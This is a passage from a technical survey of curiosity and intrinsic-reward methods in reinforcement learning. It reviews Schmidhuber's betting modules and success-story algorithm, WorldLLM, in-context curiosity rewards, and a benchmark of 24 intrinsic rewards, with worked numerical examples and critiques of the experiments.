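The agent needs the critic's estimate because the final error can't be known in advance. Bhaskara and Wang assume that the final error will be the lowest the model can reach, which leaves out forgetting. Their reward doesn't penalise a visit that makes the model worse elsewhere, though it does reward the agent for returning to a place the model has forgotten, since the error there is again above the minimum.

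They also tested a simpler reward, which they treat as a version of Schmidhuber's 1991 idea. It equals the drop in error on the current observation after one training step. With this reward, the final error on the learnable half of the grid was 2.939, worse than the 2.348 of random movement and the 1.858 of Curiosity-Critic. Late in training, the agent spent 32% of its time in that half, compared with 43% for random movement and 71% for Curiosity-Critic.

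When the model outputs 0.5 and the coin lands heads, training might move the output to 0.55, which reduces the error on that toss from 0.5 to 0.45. Tails would reduce the error by the same amount, by moving the output to 0.45. The agent earns a reward of 0.05 per toss for ever because it tests the model on the observation the model has just trained on. Schmidhuber's confidence network avoids this problem by learning from the errors the world model makes before it trains on each outcome. Bhaskara and Wang's result is good evidence against the one-step shortcut, but they did not test the 1991 algorithm.

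The critic can also be wrong early in training. If its estimate for a noisy cell is too low, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic the data it needs to correct the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the agent gets little or no reward in that cell and has little reason to return, so the error can persist. The critic did overestimate in the learnable cells, where the correct value is zero but its estimate rose for about 500 steps before it began to fall. The agent kept visiting those cells because it took 30% of its actions at random.

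An agent given the exact noise level of every cell reached an error of 1.736, so the learned critic came close to the best possible result for this kind of reward. A table-based critic did nearly as well in the end, at 1.912, but took 25,300 steps to bring the error below 3, against 13,400 for the network. The network has an advantage in this grid because a cell's column alone determines whether it is noisy, so what the network learns in one cell applies to the whole column.

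*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces Learning Progress Monitoring, another method with two networks. In tests with several kinds of noise, it explored more efficiently than methods that reward prediction error.

### Measuring progress without training steps

Agents with neural world models normally have to train the model to find out how much an observation improves it. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using in-context learning, the ability of a large sequence model to pick up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. They measure an observation's value by comparing the model's predictions with and without it in the input.

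Their standard of comparison is the information gain about the environment's hidden rules, a measure that goes back to Lindley's work in 1956. They compared it with three rewards:

- Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation. It is a form of prediction error.
- The description-length reward is the improvement in predicting the same observation once the model has taken it into account.
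- The future-prediction reward is the improvement in predicting all later observations in the episode.

On the first toss of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, the surprisal is 1 bit. The information gain about the bias is only 0.28 bits on average, and the other 0.72 bits are randomness that learning can't remove. If the coin lands heads, the predicted probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the description-length reward is log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. The future-prediction reward averages 0.08 bits if there is one more toss to predict, and approaches 0.28 as the number of later tosses grows. After thousands of tosses, all of these measures are close to zero except surprisal, which still averages about the coin's entropy.

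Elmoznino and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever each outcome depends only on the action and the hidden rules. On average, the information gain is at least as large as the future-prediction reward and no larger than the description-length reward.

The future-prediction reward can differ from the information gain when an outcome also depends on the current state, as it does in a maze. If a trapdoor drops the agent into one of two rooms at random, seeing which room it is in helps the model predict what comes next, so the reward is positive even if the model already knows exactly how the trapdoor works. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward that uses a finite number of the model's predictions can match the information gain in every environment of this kind. In theory, the agent could judge each observation only by its effect on predictions of the very distant future,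 but sequence models are poor at predicting across such long gaps.

They tested the rewards on three problems:

- In the first, an agent measures an unknown function at points on an 8-by-8 checkerboard, where half the tiles give almost exact readings and the other half very noisy ones.
- The second is the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 279,936 possible codes and eight guesses.
- In the third, the agent has five trials to work out how potions transform stones.

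The last two also had a noisy version, in which one colour or one type of stone produced random results.

Without noise, surprisal worked about as well as the other rewards in Mastermind and the stone problem. With noise, it did worse than random choice in both of these and on the checkerboard. On the checkerboard, the agent's surprisal reward rose during training while the data it collected became less useful. The other two rewards still worked with noise, and on the checkerboard, agents trained on them did as well as one trained directly on the final test score.

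In all three problems, however, outcomes depend only on the action and the hidden rules, so the proofs already gave reason to expect these rewards to do well. The experiments don't show how the rewards would perform in a maze or a video game. The sequence model had also learned from random actions, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that such a model makes worse predictions on data that a purposeful agent collects.

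### When the model improves in jumps

A reward for progress also depends on how the world model learns. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, used a small language model, Phi-3-mini, as the world model for a text game. The player can water seeds to grow plants, feed a plant to a baby cow or sheep, and feed two plants to a baby elephant. The language model's weights stay fixed. A second copy of the model writes hypotheses about the game's rules, and the system puts these into the first copy's prompt. Each round, the system tries new hypotheses and normally keeps them if they make the observed results more probable. It also has a small chance of accepting worse ones.

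A separate reinforcement learning agent plays the game to collect the evidence. Levy and colleagues gave it one of three intrinsic rewards. The first was prediction error. The second was learning progress, the absolute change in the log-probability of a result between the old hypotheses and the new ones, so the agent was rewarded as much for forgetting as for improvement. The third averaged this progress over time and within six types of event that the researchers defined by hand.

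In the table, a score of 1 would mean perfect predictions throughout training, and 0 means predictions no better than those made without hypotheses. The scores are averages over eight runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a big animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress, averaged | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| None (random actions) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
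| Learning progress | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Plain learning progress did worst because the world model soon almost stopped changing. The model could change only when the system accepted new hypotheses, and the acceptance rate fell from about 20% at the start to about 2% later, so most rewards were exactly zero. The agent fell back on random behaviour and mainly collected examples of walking up to objects. Averaging still gave the agent some reward between changes, but Levy and colleagues had to tune it carefully. With too little averaging, the agent's behaviour kept collapsing and recovering, and with too much, it kept pursuing rewards for things the model had learned long before. The averaged version's advantage over random actions was also small compared with the variation between runs.

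The game suited prediction error as a reward unusually well. Its rules contain no randomness, so the agent could not get stuck on unpredictable noise. The more complicated events also have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so the largest errors led the agent to the events it most needed to see. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that more complex environments may not have this convenient order.

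Even with prediction error as the reward, the final hypotheses were of limited use. The correct result was among the world model's three most probable answers in 74% of tests for growing a plant, but in only 2% for a small animal and 29% for a big one. Levy and colleagues suggest adding a little prediction error to the progress reward to keep it from disappearing, although someone would have to decide how much.

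## Two modules betting on experiments they invent

Schmidhuber's earlier agents had to predict every detail of their next input, such as every pixel of a camera image. This can hide simple regularities. For example, anyone can predict that the ground will be wet ten minutes into a rain shower, even though nobody can predict where each drop will land. A model that has to predict every drop makes large errors however much it learns about the ground.

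Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber developed an agent that chooses what to predict by inventing small programs, each of which ends in a result such as yes or no. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) gives the example of an agent asking whether storage cell 15 will contain the value 5 if it runs a certain program until the program reaches a special interrupt action. The program can act on the world, observe what happens and calculate something from it. Only the answer counts, so the agent can ignore every other detail. The features that Pathak and colleagues used in 2017 also leave out details, but a single training rule determines which ones, whereas each of these programs can pick out something different.

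### One round of betting

The agent has two modules of the same design, which Schmidhuber called the left brain and the right brain. Each module chooses actions and makes predictions, so the agent has no separate controller and world model. *Unsupervised Minimax* (Schmidhuber, 2019) explains how the modules bet against each other.

Suppose that a lamp lights on every second press of a lever. The right module has learned this, while the left module predicts that the lamp lights on every press. A round could go like this:

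1. The modules jointly put together a program. It presses the lever four times, counts how often the lamp lights and writes the count in cell 15. The answer is yes if the cell then contains 2.
2. The left module bets on no, because it predicts a count of 4. The right module bets on yes. Either could have refused to bet.
3. Because the bets differ, the agent runs the program.
4. Cell 15 contains 2, so the right module receives a reward of +1 and the left module −1.
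5. The left module learns from the result.

Unsigned reading notes on Schmidhuber's 2002 account, *Exploring the Predictable*, describe a simple way to carry out the last step, in which the system copies the winner's recent changes to the loser. Both modules then predict yes, so they have nothing left to bet on, and the winner needs a new question to earn more.

If a module wins a certain kind of bet with probability p, its average payoff is

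p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

For a fair coin, p is 0.5 and the average payoff is zero, whichever side the module bets on. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a module that bets on heads gains an average of 0.4 per toss while the other module bets on tails and loses 0.4. These gains end once the other module stops betting on tails.

The 1990 controller could earn reward from noise. Here, a module earns reward only if its prediction is right and its opponent's is wrong, which no module can achieve consistently when the outcome is noise.

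Schmidhuber also proposed deducting a small amount from both modules for each step of computation. If the deduction is 0.001 per step, each module loses 0.1 when they run a 100-step program, and betting on a fair coin now loses 0.1 per toss on average. A bet on such a program yields an average gain only if 2p − 1 is more than 0.1, so p must be above 0.55. For a 500-step program, p must be above 0.75. The deduction therefore favours short experiments, and the modules have a reason to try longer ones only when the short ones no longer produce disagreements.

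The modules don't need to calculate any of this. They learn by trial and error which programs and bets bring reward.

### Programs that change themselves

The programs use a small set of instructions that read inputs, act on the environment, do arithmetic on numbered storage cells, or jump to another part of the program if a condition holds. These instructions can express any computation that fits within the available storage and time.

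*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) explains in detail how a single learner can write programs of this kind. The learner has a row of program cells, each with a table of probabilities for the numbers it might contain. It draws a number for the current cell to use as an instruction, then draws numbers for the next cells to use as the instruction's arguments. For example, 1, 4, 2, 6 means "subtract the contents of cell 2 from those of cell 4 and store the result in cell 6". At first every number is equally likely, so the programs are random.

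In the betting system, both modules influence which program the agent draws. If the agent multiplied their probabilities, for example, either module could almost rule out an instruction by giving it a probability close to zero.

One instruction, IncProb, changes the tables themselves. It raises one probability by 15% and rescales the others in the same cell, but no probability may fall below 0.001, so no instruction ever becomes impossible. The learner draws IncProb from the same tables as every other instruction, so a program can make later self-modifications more or less likely, or direct them at particular cells. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) drew no explicit line between learning and learning how to learn, since the same instructions do both. That report used an earlier version of the language, which also had an instruction that copies a probability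 into storage so that a program could calculate with it.

This makes it easy for the learner to damage itself. Most changes made by random programs are useless or harmful, so the system needs a way to undo them.

### The success-story algorithm

Before each change, the learner saves the old probabilities on a stack, from which it removes the newest entry first. It also saves checkpoints, each recording the time and the total reward so far. From time to time, the success-story algorithm calculates the average reward per step since each checkpoint. If the average since the newest checkpoint is no higher than the average since the one before it, the algorithm undoes all changes made after the newest checkpoint and deletes that checkpoint. It then compares the next pair.

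If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the remaining checkpoints from oldest to newest, the algorithm ensures that

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

Suppose a learner has collected a reward of 100 by step 1,000, but only 10 more by step 1,200.

| Starting point | Reward by then | Average since then, at step 1,000 | Average since then, at step 1,200 |
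|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Step 400 | 20 | 0.133 | 0.113 |
| Step 800 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Step 1,000 | 100 | – | 0.050 |

At step 1,000 the averages rise from each starting point to the next, so the algorithm keeps all the changes and adds a checkpoint. At step 1,200 the average since step 1,000 is below the average since step 800, so the algorithm undoes the changes made after step 1,000. The average since step 800 is also below the average since step 400, so it undoes the changes made between steps 800 and 1,000 too. It keeps the changes made between steps 400 and 800 because the average since step 400, 0.113, is still above the average since the previous starting point, 0.092.

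These averages include the time spent on learning, so a slow learning procedure has to increase reward enough to make up for the time it takes. A program can also delay the next evaluation with the instruction EndSelfMod, which ends a series of changes and sets how many more rewards must arrive before the algorithm evaluates those changes. This gives changes with delayed benefits time to show them.

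Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm in a maze with seven goals of increasing difficulty. The learner searched for programs that reached the goals, and after each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions it had used. With the best learning rate for each version, the learner needed a total of 1.82 million steps without the algorithm and 0.87 million with it. The algorithm kept only about 6% of the changes. In one case it undid changes that had made the solution for the fifth goal too dominant, which helped the learner find a program for the sixth.

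The algorithm protects the learner's lifetime rate of reward, and it can discard any particular skill to do so. In the maze, the learner still had to reach the old goals when a new one was added, so forgetting them would have reduced its reward. Another experiment in the same paper dropped old problems. The learner had to calculate x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. Its final program subtracts y from z, subtracts the result from x, and squares that three times. These steps produce the answers to every problem except the first, x + y. By then the learner no longer met that problem, so losing the solution did not reduce its reward.

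The algorithm can undo a change even after it has survived many checks. Schmidhuber and colleagues write that "No bias shift is safe forever", where a bias shift is a change to the learner's probabilities. The algorithm has only one history to judge by, so if reward drops because the environment has become harsher, it may undo changes that did not cause the drop.

A small modern reconstruction, *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, ran into this problem. Its agent has to reach the four corners of a tiny maze, one after another. Reward drops whenever the goal moves, and under the strict rule this drop cleared the whole stack, so the reconstruction had to protect each change for its first 200 steps. With this protection, the agent reached the current goal in 83% of late trials, compared with 70% for an agent that never undid changes. An agent that started from scratch for each goal managed 100%, so in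 this maze what the agent carried over still hindered it. The reconstruction makes its changes by an ordinary gradient method rather than by self-modifying programs, so these results are only a rough guide to the original.

In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber instead stored successful programs in memory that the learner could not modify. In his 2010 overview, he recommended replacing the success-story algorithm with variants of this method in future versions of the betting system. In 2019, he wrote that PowerPlay, his later system that re-checks old skills, presumably deals better with catastrophic forgetting.

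### Stalemates and shared mistakes

The modules can't both profit from staged bets, because whatever one wins the other loses. But if the left module wins nearly every bet, the right module does best by refusing all of them, and the agent then stops running experiments. Copying the winner's changes to the loser evens out the contest, and a minimum probability for every instruction ensures that some bets still happen by chance, but neither measure guarantees a steady supply of worthwhile experiments. Copying also makes the modules more alike, so new disagreements have to come from later changes.

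Zero-sum bets are also awkward for the success-story algorithm, which keeps changes only if the reward rate rises. If bets are the only reward, a rise for one module over any period means an equal fall for the other. Schmidhuber and colleagues reported that learners could still make lasting progress in some zero-sum games. In their example, three agents each earned +1 for catching their prey and −1 for being caught. Each agent lost a lot of reward over its life, but kept the changes that slowed its losses.

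A more basic weakness is that the modules never bet when they agree, even if both are wrong. If both predicted that the lamp lights on every press, both would answer no to the question about cell 15, and neither could earn anything by testing it. The mistake could last indefinitely, as in Schmidhuber's deadlock. The 1990 agent would have handled this case better, because it earned reward for any wrong prediction.

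Schmidhuber wrote in his 2010 overview that what counts as novel depends on what the opponent already knows. If only the left module forgets how the lamp works, the right module can win bets about it again, which gives the left module an incentive to relearn it. If both forget, the betting rules don't penalise the loss. The lamp's behaviour becomes novel again, and the agent can earn reward for rediscovering it.

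The reward also goes to the module that already had the right answer, while the module that learns something loses reward. In the 1991 design, by contrast, the agent earned reward for its own progress. A lucky guess earns as much reward as knowledge. If the system then copies the winner's changes, it may spread a change that had nothing to do with the win.

These arguments are based on the rules of the game and don't establish how often such failures occur. In Schmidhuber's own simulations the modules kept betting, and in some simulations the betting helped the agent collect external reward faster.

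### Experiments encoded as neural networks

Herrmann and colleagues returned to abstract yes-or-no questions in 2022, and called the betting system the closest earlier approach to theirs. Their design again has one controller and one world model. The controller writes no list of instructions. It outputs all the weights of a temporary neural network, and that network is the experiment. The full design works as follows:

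1. When the controller's START unit rises above 0.5, the controller outputs the weights of the experiment network.
2. The world model takes these weights as input and predicts the probability that the answer will be yes.
3. The experiment network runs. It can receive inputs from the environment and choose actions, and it stops when its HALT unit rises above 0.5.
4. The answer is yes if its RESULT unit is above 0.5 at that moment, and otherwise no.
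5. The world model trains on this result and all earlier ones, then predicts the answer again. The controller's intrinsic reward is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler distance between the new prediction and the old one.

If training moves the predicted probability of yes from 0.1 to 0.8, the distance is 1.97 bits. If it moves from 0.5 to 0.55, as it might after a coin toss, the distance is only 0.007 bits. The controller therefore gets the largest reward when the model was confident and wrong. The world model could also change its prediction a lot by memorising the result of a single toss, and the controller would be rewarded even though the model had learned nothing useful. Herrmann and colleagues limit this with regularisation, a restraint on training that discourages memorising.

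This design avoids the stalemate between two bettors because the world model can't reject a question. It can also discover mistakes that two modules would leave untested because they agree. As in the betting system, each time step carries a small penalty, which favours short experiments. If physical actions carry a larger penalty than computation, the controller also has an incentive to start with "thought experiments", which run entirely inside the network.

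Herrmann and colleagues tested two simplified versions separately. In one, an agent moved through a two-dimensional field of forces, losing 0.1 reward per time step and receiving 100 whenever it came very close to a goal. Each experiment was a simple network without memory, plus a number that set how long the experiment ran. The intrinsic reward was the world model's prediction error, which was safe because the environment contained no randomness. The controller learned from gradients calculated through the environment. These carried no information about where the goal was, but the experiments still led to effective exploration. Few real environments allow such gradients, though Herrmann and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning could replace them.

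The other version ran only thought experiments, in recurrent networks with no contact with an environment, and rewarded the controller for information gain. Some experiments that were interesting at first became boring during training. Herrmann and colleagues left combining the two versions for future work. They had therefore not yet tested information gain on experiments that act in an unpredictable world, where the choice of reward matters most.

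Both the bets and the 2022 reward measure an experiment's value only after it has run. A surprising answer may lead to many further discoveries or to none. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as a rule of thumb for how much further compression progress some data or a task will allow. They use the mathematics of shortest programs to investigate how far an agent could predict this progress in advance.

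## How the 1990s agents were tested and what the tests showed

Schmidhuber and his co-workers tested their curious agents mainly in small artificial worlds. They had written the rules of these worlds, so they could check an agent's world model against those rules, which is rarely possible with a real robot. They usually measured how many steps an agent needed to get its model right, and compared this with the number needed by an agent that acted at random. They tested in only a few experiments whether the agent could then use what it had learned.

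### The 1991 world

The 1991 agent, which earned reward when its expected errors fell, moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states. The world reacted to the agent's behaviour, partly by fixed rules and partly at random, and the world model had to predict these reactions. Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiments.

Schmidhuber measured the model's quality by adding up its squared errors on the fixed reactions only. Training cannot improve predictions of the random ones, so leaving them out was sensible. This error fell up to ten times faster with the curious agent than with random search. The agent soon found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them.

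"Up to ten times" is a best case, and the size of any such gain depends heavily on the world. An agent that wastes no steps learns about ten times faster than a random walk if only one random step in ten teaches it anything, but only about twice as fast if half of them do. Schmidhuber's conference paper doesn't give the share of random reactions or the number of runs, and refers readers to a technical report.

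A modern reconstruction, *curiosity-three-regions*, shows how small the gain can be. At each step, its agent picks one of three regions and tries to predict a number there. One region has four fixed answers, another produces pure noise, and the third has 128 fixed answers, so it takes much longer to learn. After 200 random steps, the agent favours regions where its error has recently dropped.

In all ten runs of 5,000 steps, the agent visited the third region most often, but on average it spent only 44% of its time there, compared with 32% on the noise and 24% on the four easy answers. Picking regions at random would have given each a third. The reward in this version counts drops in error but ignores rises, so chance fluctuations in the noisy region keep earning reward. The agent can also jump to any region in one step, so it never has to learn a route, the task where curiosity can help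 most compared with choosing at random.

### Ten states and ten actions

Storck and colleagues published fuller results for their 1995 agent, which earned reward when an observation changed its estimated probabilities. Their first world was the chain of ten states described earlier, in which only the last state behaves randomly. They added up the Kullback-Leibler distances between the estimated and true probabilities for all 100 combinations of state and action, so a lower total means a more accurate model. An "experiment" is a single action, and the two columns for curious agents differ in how the agent measured the change in its estimates.

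| Experiments | Random search | Curious agent (entropy difference) | Curious agent (absolute difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204.93 | 204.93 | 204.93 |
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 2,048 | 3.40 | 40.59 | 21.98 |
| 4,096 | 2.74 | 10.57 | 5.30 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 | 2.30 |
| 32,768 | 3.43 | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| 65,536 | 2.03 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 131,072 | 1.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
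| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

After 1,024 experiments, the random agent had a much better model than the curious agents. The curious agents overtook it only between 8,192 and 16,384 experiments, after more than 80 experiments per combination of state and action. Storck and colleagues wrote that their method takes a while to find out where it can learn something and then quickly surpasses random search. This description understates how poorly the curious agents did in the first half of the table.

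The starting value helps explain the slow start. It equals 89 × ln 10, which is what we would expect if an untried action counts as a guess that all ten next states are equally likely. Each untried predictable action then adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the total, and a single try removes that amount. The world has 90 predictable actions, and 89 of them remain untried after one experiment. A random agent soon tries nearly all of them, but the curious agents were still at about 66 after 1,024 experiments, the equivalent of almost 30 untried actions. They got no reward for trying an action for the first time, so once they had discovered the last state, they hurried through the others without trying every action.

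Late in the test, only the last state still mattered, and the error there roughly halved each time the number of experiments quadrupled. (A true Kullback-Leibler distance should fall to about a quarter, so Storck and colleagues probably calculated it a little differently, perhaps by summing absolute values.) At that rate, an error a third as large, 0.35 against 1.07, corresponds to about nine times as much useful data. This fits well with the layout of the world, in which an agent that always moves forward visits the last state more than eight times as often as a random one.

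### A hundred states and a hundred actions

The second world of Storck and colleagues is the same chain with 100 states and 100 actions, so each action in the last state has 100 equally likely results. This time they measured the total entropy of the agent's estimates. The true total is 460.5, because each of the 100 actions in the last state has an entropy of ln 100, or 4.605, and the predictable actions add nothing. Estimates based on few observations are too low, so the total rises towards 460.5 as the agent learns.

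| Entropy reached | Steps with random search | Steps with curiosity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 3.0 million | 1.1 million | 2.7 |
| 370 | 29 million | 2.5 million | 12 |
| 459 | 1.6 billion | 26 million | 62 |
| 460 | not computed | 68 million | – |

The factor of 62 is large, but the random agent's result follows almost entirely from the layout. After n observations of an action with 100 equally likely results, the estimated entropy is too low by about 99/(2n). To bring the total to 459, the agent needs about 3,260 observations of each action in the last state, or 326,000 visits to that state. A random agent gets there once every 4,951 steps on average, so it needs about 1.6 billion steps, which matches the published figure. The table has no random-search result for 460, but by the same calculation it would have taken about 4.7 billion steps, some 70 times as many as the curious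 agent needed.

The curious agent needed about 80 steps per visit, while an agent that always moved forward would need 50.5. Q-learning's achievement was therefore to find a route of up to 99 steps and mostly follow it, even though the reward at the end kept shrinking.

Putting all the information in the last state made the agent's task much easier. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Storck and colleagues used, a reward 99 steps away counts for only about 1/34,000 of its value. The agent could still follow such a weak signal because the first 99 states offered no lasting reward. A little randomness in the first state would have kept the agent there until the local reward fell below that tiny amount. If every state had been as random as the last one, every step would have been informative, and random search would have done about as well as curiosity.

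The change of measure also helped. An action that always has the same result adds zero to the entropy whether or not the agent has tried it, so the agent could have ignored most of the 9,900 predictable actions in this world without affecting its score. In the small world, the curious agents fell behind at the start because they neglected such actions.

Schmidhuber predicted in 1991 that curiosity would bring larger benefits in more complex environments. The results from the two worlds tested in 1995 fit this prediction. But the second world is only a longer copy of the first with a smaller share of informative steps, so the results provide little evidence about worlds that are complex in other ways.

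### The betting modules

Schmidhuber also studied how the behaviour of the 1997 to 2002 agents changed over time. He plotted how often the two betting modules used each of their instructions, with and without external reward.

According to the reading notes on *Exploring the Predictable*, the modules spent most of their time betting when there was no external reward. At first they seldom surprised each other, and one module won for long periods. Later they surprised each other quite often. With external reward, the modules first explored, then collected the reward once they knew where it was and how to get it.

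Schmidhuber saw developmental stages in this. The second pattern is more convincing because the agent's exploration led to something it could use. More frequent surprises don't prove that the modules have learned more. A bet requires only that two modules' predictions differ, and they can keep differing because one module's predictions keep getting worse.

According to the notes, the betting agent earned more external reward than a conventional learner most of the time. But when the external rewards were strong, it lost its early advantage and ended up level with the conventional learner or behind it.

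The disadvantage can persist even though curiosity reward runs out as the agent learns. An external reward for, say, reaching food keeps coming, so it should eventually determine what the agent does. But betting takes time, which a learner that never bets can use to collect reward.

### Weak opponents

All the comparisons so far used random search or a learner without curiosity as the baseline. Storck and colleagues justified random search by pointing out that most researchers used some form of it. It is a reasonable first baseline, and it did better for the first 8,000 rounds in the small world. But eventually beating it shows only that some kind of directed exploration helps, not that information gain is a good way to direct it.

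Better methods for comparison were available in 1995. Storck and colleagues themselves mentioned Kaelbling's interval estimation, which keeps a confidence interval for the value of each action and picks the action with the highest upper bound. Sutton's bonus for neglected actions dated from 1990. The most obvious comparison was with Schmidhuber's own 1991 agent. Storck and colleagues dismissed the earlier methods, including that one, as limited to deterministic environments, yet Schmidhuber had tested it in a partly random world. Its model could not represent a full set of probabilities, but the researchers could have combined its reward with their table of counts to test whether the new reward was any better.

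Thrun and Möller had done slightly better in this respect, since they also compared their curious robot with one that headed for the goal.

The tests also showed little about forgetting. Schmidhuber's 1991 error measure would have detected it well, because the sum included reactions that the agent had learned long before, and the error would have risen again if the network had lost them. But the networks he tested were probably not prone to forgetting. He listed "non-local input/output representations" and networks with hidden units as subjects of ongoing experiments, which suggests that the first networks had a separate input for each case and no hidden units. Such a network has separate weights for each case, so it is about as safe from forgetting as the lookup table that Storck and colleagues used.

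These experiments also didn't test whether an agent could reuse a skill. The 1991 and 1995 agents only had to improve a model and had no tasks to solve. Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm in mazes where a learner had to keep reaching old goals while it learned new ones, but external reward, not curiosity, drove that learner.

### Does curiosity help with other goals?

An accurate world model is only useful if it helps the agent do something. In a 1994 student project in Munich, Jan Storck tested whether it did, using agents that also had external rewards to collect. Exploring helped the agent start exploiting what it had found sooner in one environment, but curiosity slowed it down in another. Storck and colleagues mentioned both results in 1995, wrote that one can always design an environment where curiosity does harm, and called the best balance between exploration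 and exploitation an open problem.

The small world of 1995 can illustrate how both outcomes arise, although Storck's project used other environments. Suppose one action in the last state also gives an external reward. A curious agent goes to that state and tries every action there many times, so it finds the reward quickly. Now suppose the reward comes instead from one of the nine actions in the fifth state that leave the agent where it is. The curious agent passes through that state repeatedly but mostly takes the one action that moves it on. A random agent stays there about ten steps on each pass and will probably find the reward sooner.

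Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2018), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, looked more systematically at what happens when a designer simply adds an intrinsic reward to an external one. Their intrinsic reward was predictive information, a measure of how much the current sensor readings S reveal about the next readings S′:

I(S′; S) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

H(S′) is the entropy of the next readings, which is high when the readings vary a lot. H(S′ | S) is the entropy that remains once the current readings are known, which is low when each reading can be predicted from the one before. A robot therefore gets the most reward by moving in ways that are varied but regular.

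They chose three tasks:

- A cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The external reward is zero unless the pole is within 5 degrees of upright, and it is highest in the middle of the track.
- A six-legged robot has to walk, a task that it learns in a few updates from the external reward alone.
- The third, a self-rescue task, is deliberately hard, with many variables to control and an external reward that doesn't rise smoothly.

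In the first task, the two rewards conflict. A balanced pole stays at the same angle, so the entropy of the readings and the intrinsic reward are both close to zero. A pole that keeps swinging in a regular pattern produces a much higher intrinsic reward.

Zahedi and colleagues concluded that adding the two rewards together isn't generally advisable. It greatly sped up learning only on hard tasks, and even there the robot's final performance was worse. They had chosen the other settings to suit learning without the intrinsic reward, which slightly favored the plain learner. But they repeated each cart experiment 100 times, which was far more thorough than was usual in the 1990s. They also noted that an earlier study of a reward for compression had not looked at final performance, where they found most of the problems.

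Unlike the rewards of 1991 and 1995, predictive information doesn't fade as the agent learns, so the robot always has to trade it off against the task. A reward for learning progress should do less damage in the long run. But the gains follow the same pattern as in the maze of Burda and colleagues, where an agent without curiosity never found the distant goal. Curiosity adds little when the external reward alone is enough to learn from.

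### Comparing 24 intrinsic rewards

Researchers can also keep the two rewards apart by first letting the agent explore for intrinsic reward only, then testing how well its world model supports tasks that had no influence on its exploration. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in this way.

They built all 24 rewards into Dreamer, a program that learns a world model from stored experience and trains its controller on sequences the model generates. They sorted the rewards into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's predictions, entropy rewards favour rarely visited states, and competency rewards favour behaviour with reliably distinguishable results. They also tried three ways of training the world model. One reconstructs the agent's observations, for example as images, while the other two work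 only with compressed features.

The environments were 25 control tasks with simulated bodies, a kitchen with a robot arm, and Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and combines them into tools. The agents explored for a million steps in the control tasks and five million in Craftax.

The first test measured how well an agent performs a task it hasn't practised. During exploration, a second controller learned the task inside the world model, using rewards that the agent came across but did not pursue. In the control tasks, many of the curious agents matched an agent trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, the best curious agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score, and many of the entropy and competency rewards did no better than random exploration.

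In the second test, which measured transfer, a simulated walker explored an environment made for standing, and the researchers then tested its world model on standing, walking and running. When the walker received readings from its joints, the best models matched or nearly matched those of an agent trained on the task. When it received camera images, curiosity and entropy rewards still worked well, but competency rewards did much worse.

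In the third test, the researchers gave each agent a limited amount of practice on a task. They kept the agent's world model and stored experience but replaced its controller with an untrained one, so any advantage had to come from what the agent had learned about its world. In Craftax, the best agent scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

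This is a saving of 84% in practice steps, but it leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With these included, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps to reach a score that takes 3.1 million without curiosity. Exploring first would save steps overall only if the agent also learned a second task in the same world, and if that task benefited as much as the first, which took about 2.6 million fewer steps to practice.

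Never Give Up, a reward published in 2020, performed best in Craftax. It multiplies the output of random network distillation by a measure of how different the current state is from earlier ones in the same episode. Keller and colleagues also compared ten of the rewards by their average gain across nine settings.

| Intrinsic reward | What it measures | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Distance from known states, in features learned for the purpose | 25.8% |
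| Never Give Up | Novelty in the episode × novelty over the agent's lifetime | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | Novelty over the agent's lifetime | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | How much five world models differ in their predictions | 19.8% |
| MAX | The same idea, with predicted probabilities | 18.0% |
| Vanilla Curiosity | Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% |
| ICM | Prediction error in the features of Pathak and colleagues | 12.8% |
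| CIG | Disagreement, adjusted for what earlier steps have already covered | 10.7% |
| C-TeC | Curiosity in a specially trained feature space | 0.8% |
| APT-style | Distance from known states, in simpler features | −1.7% |

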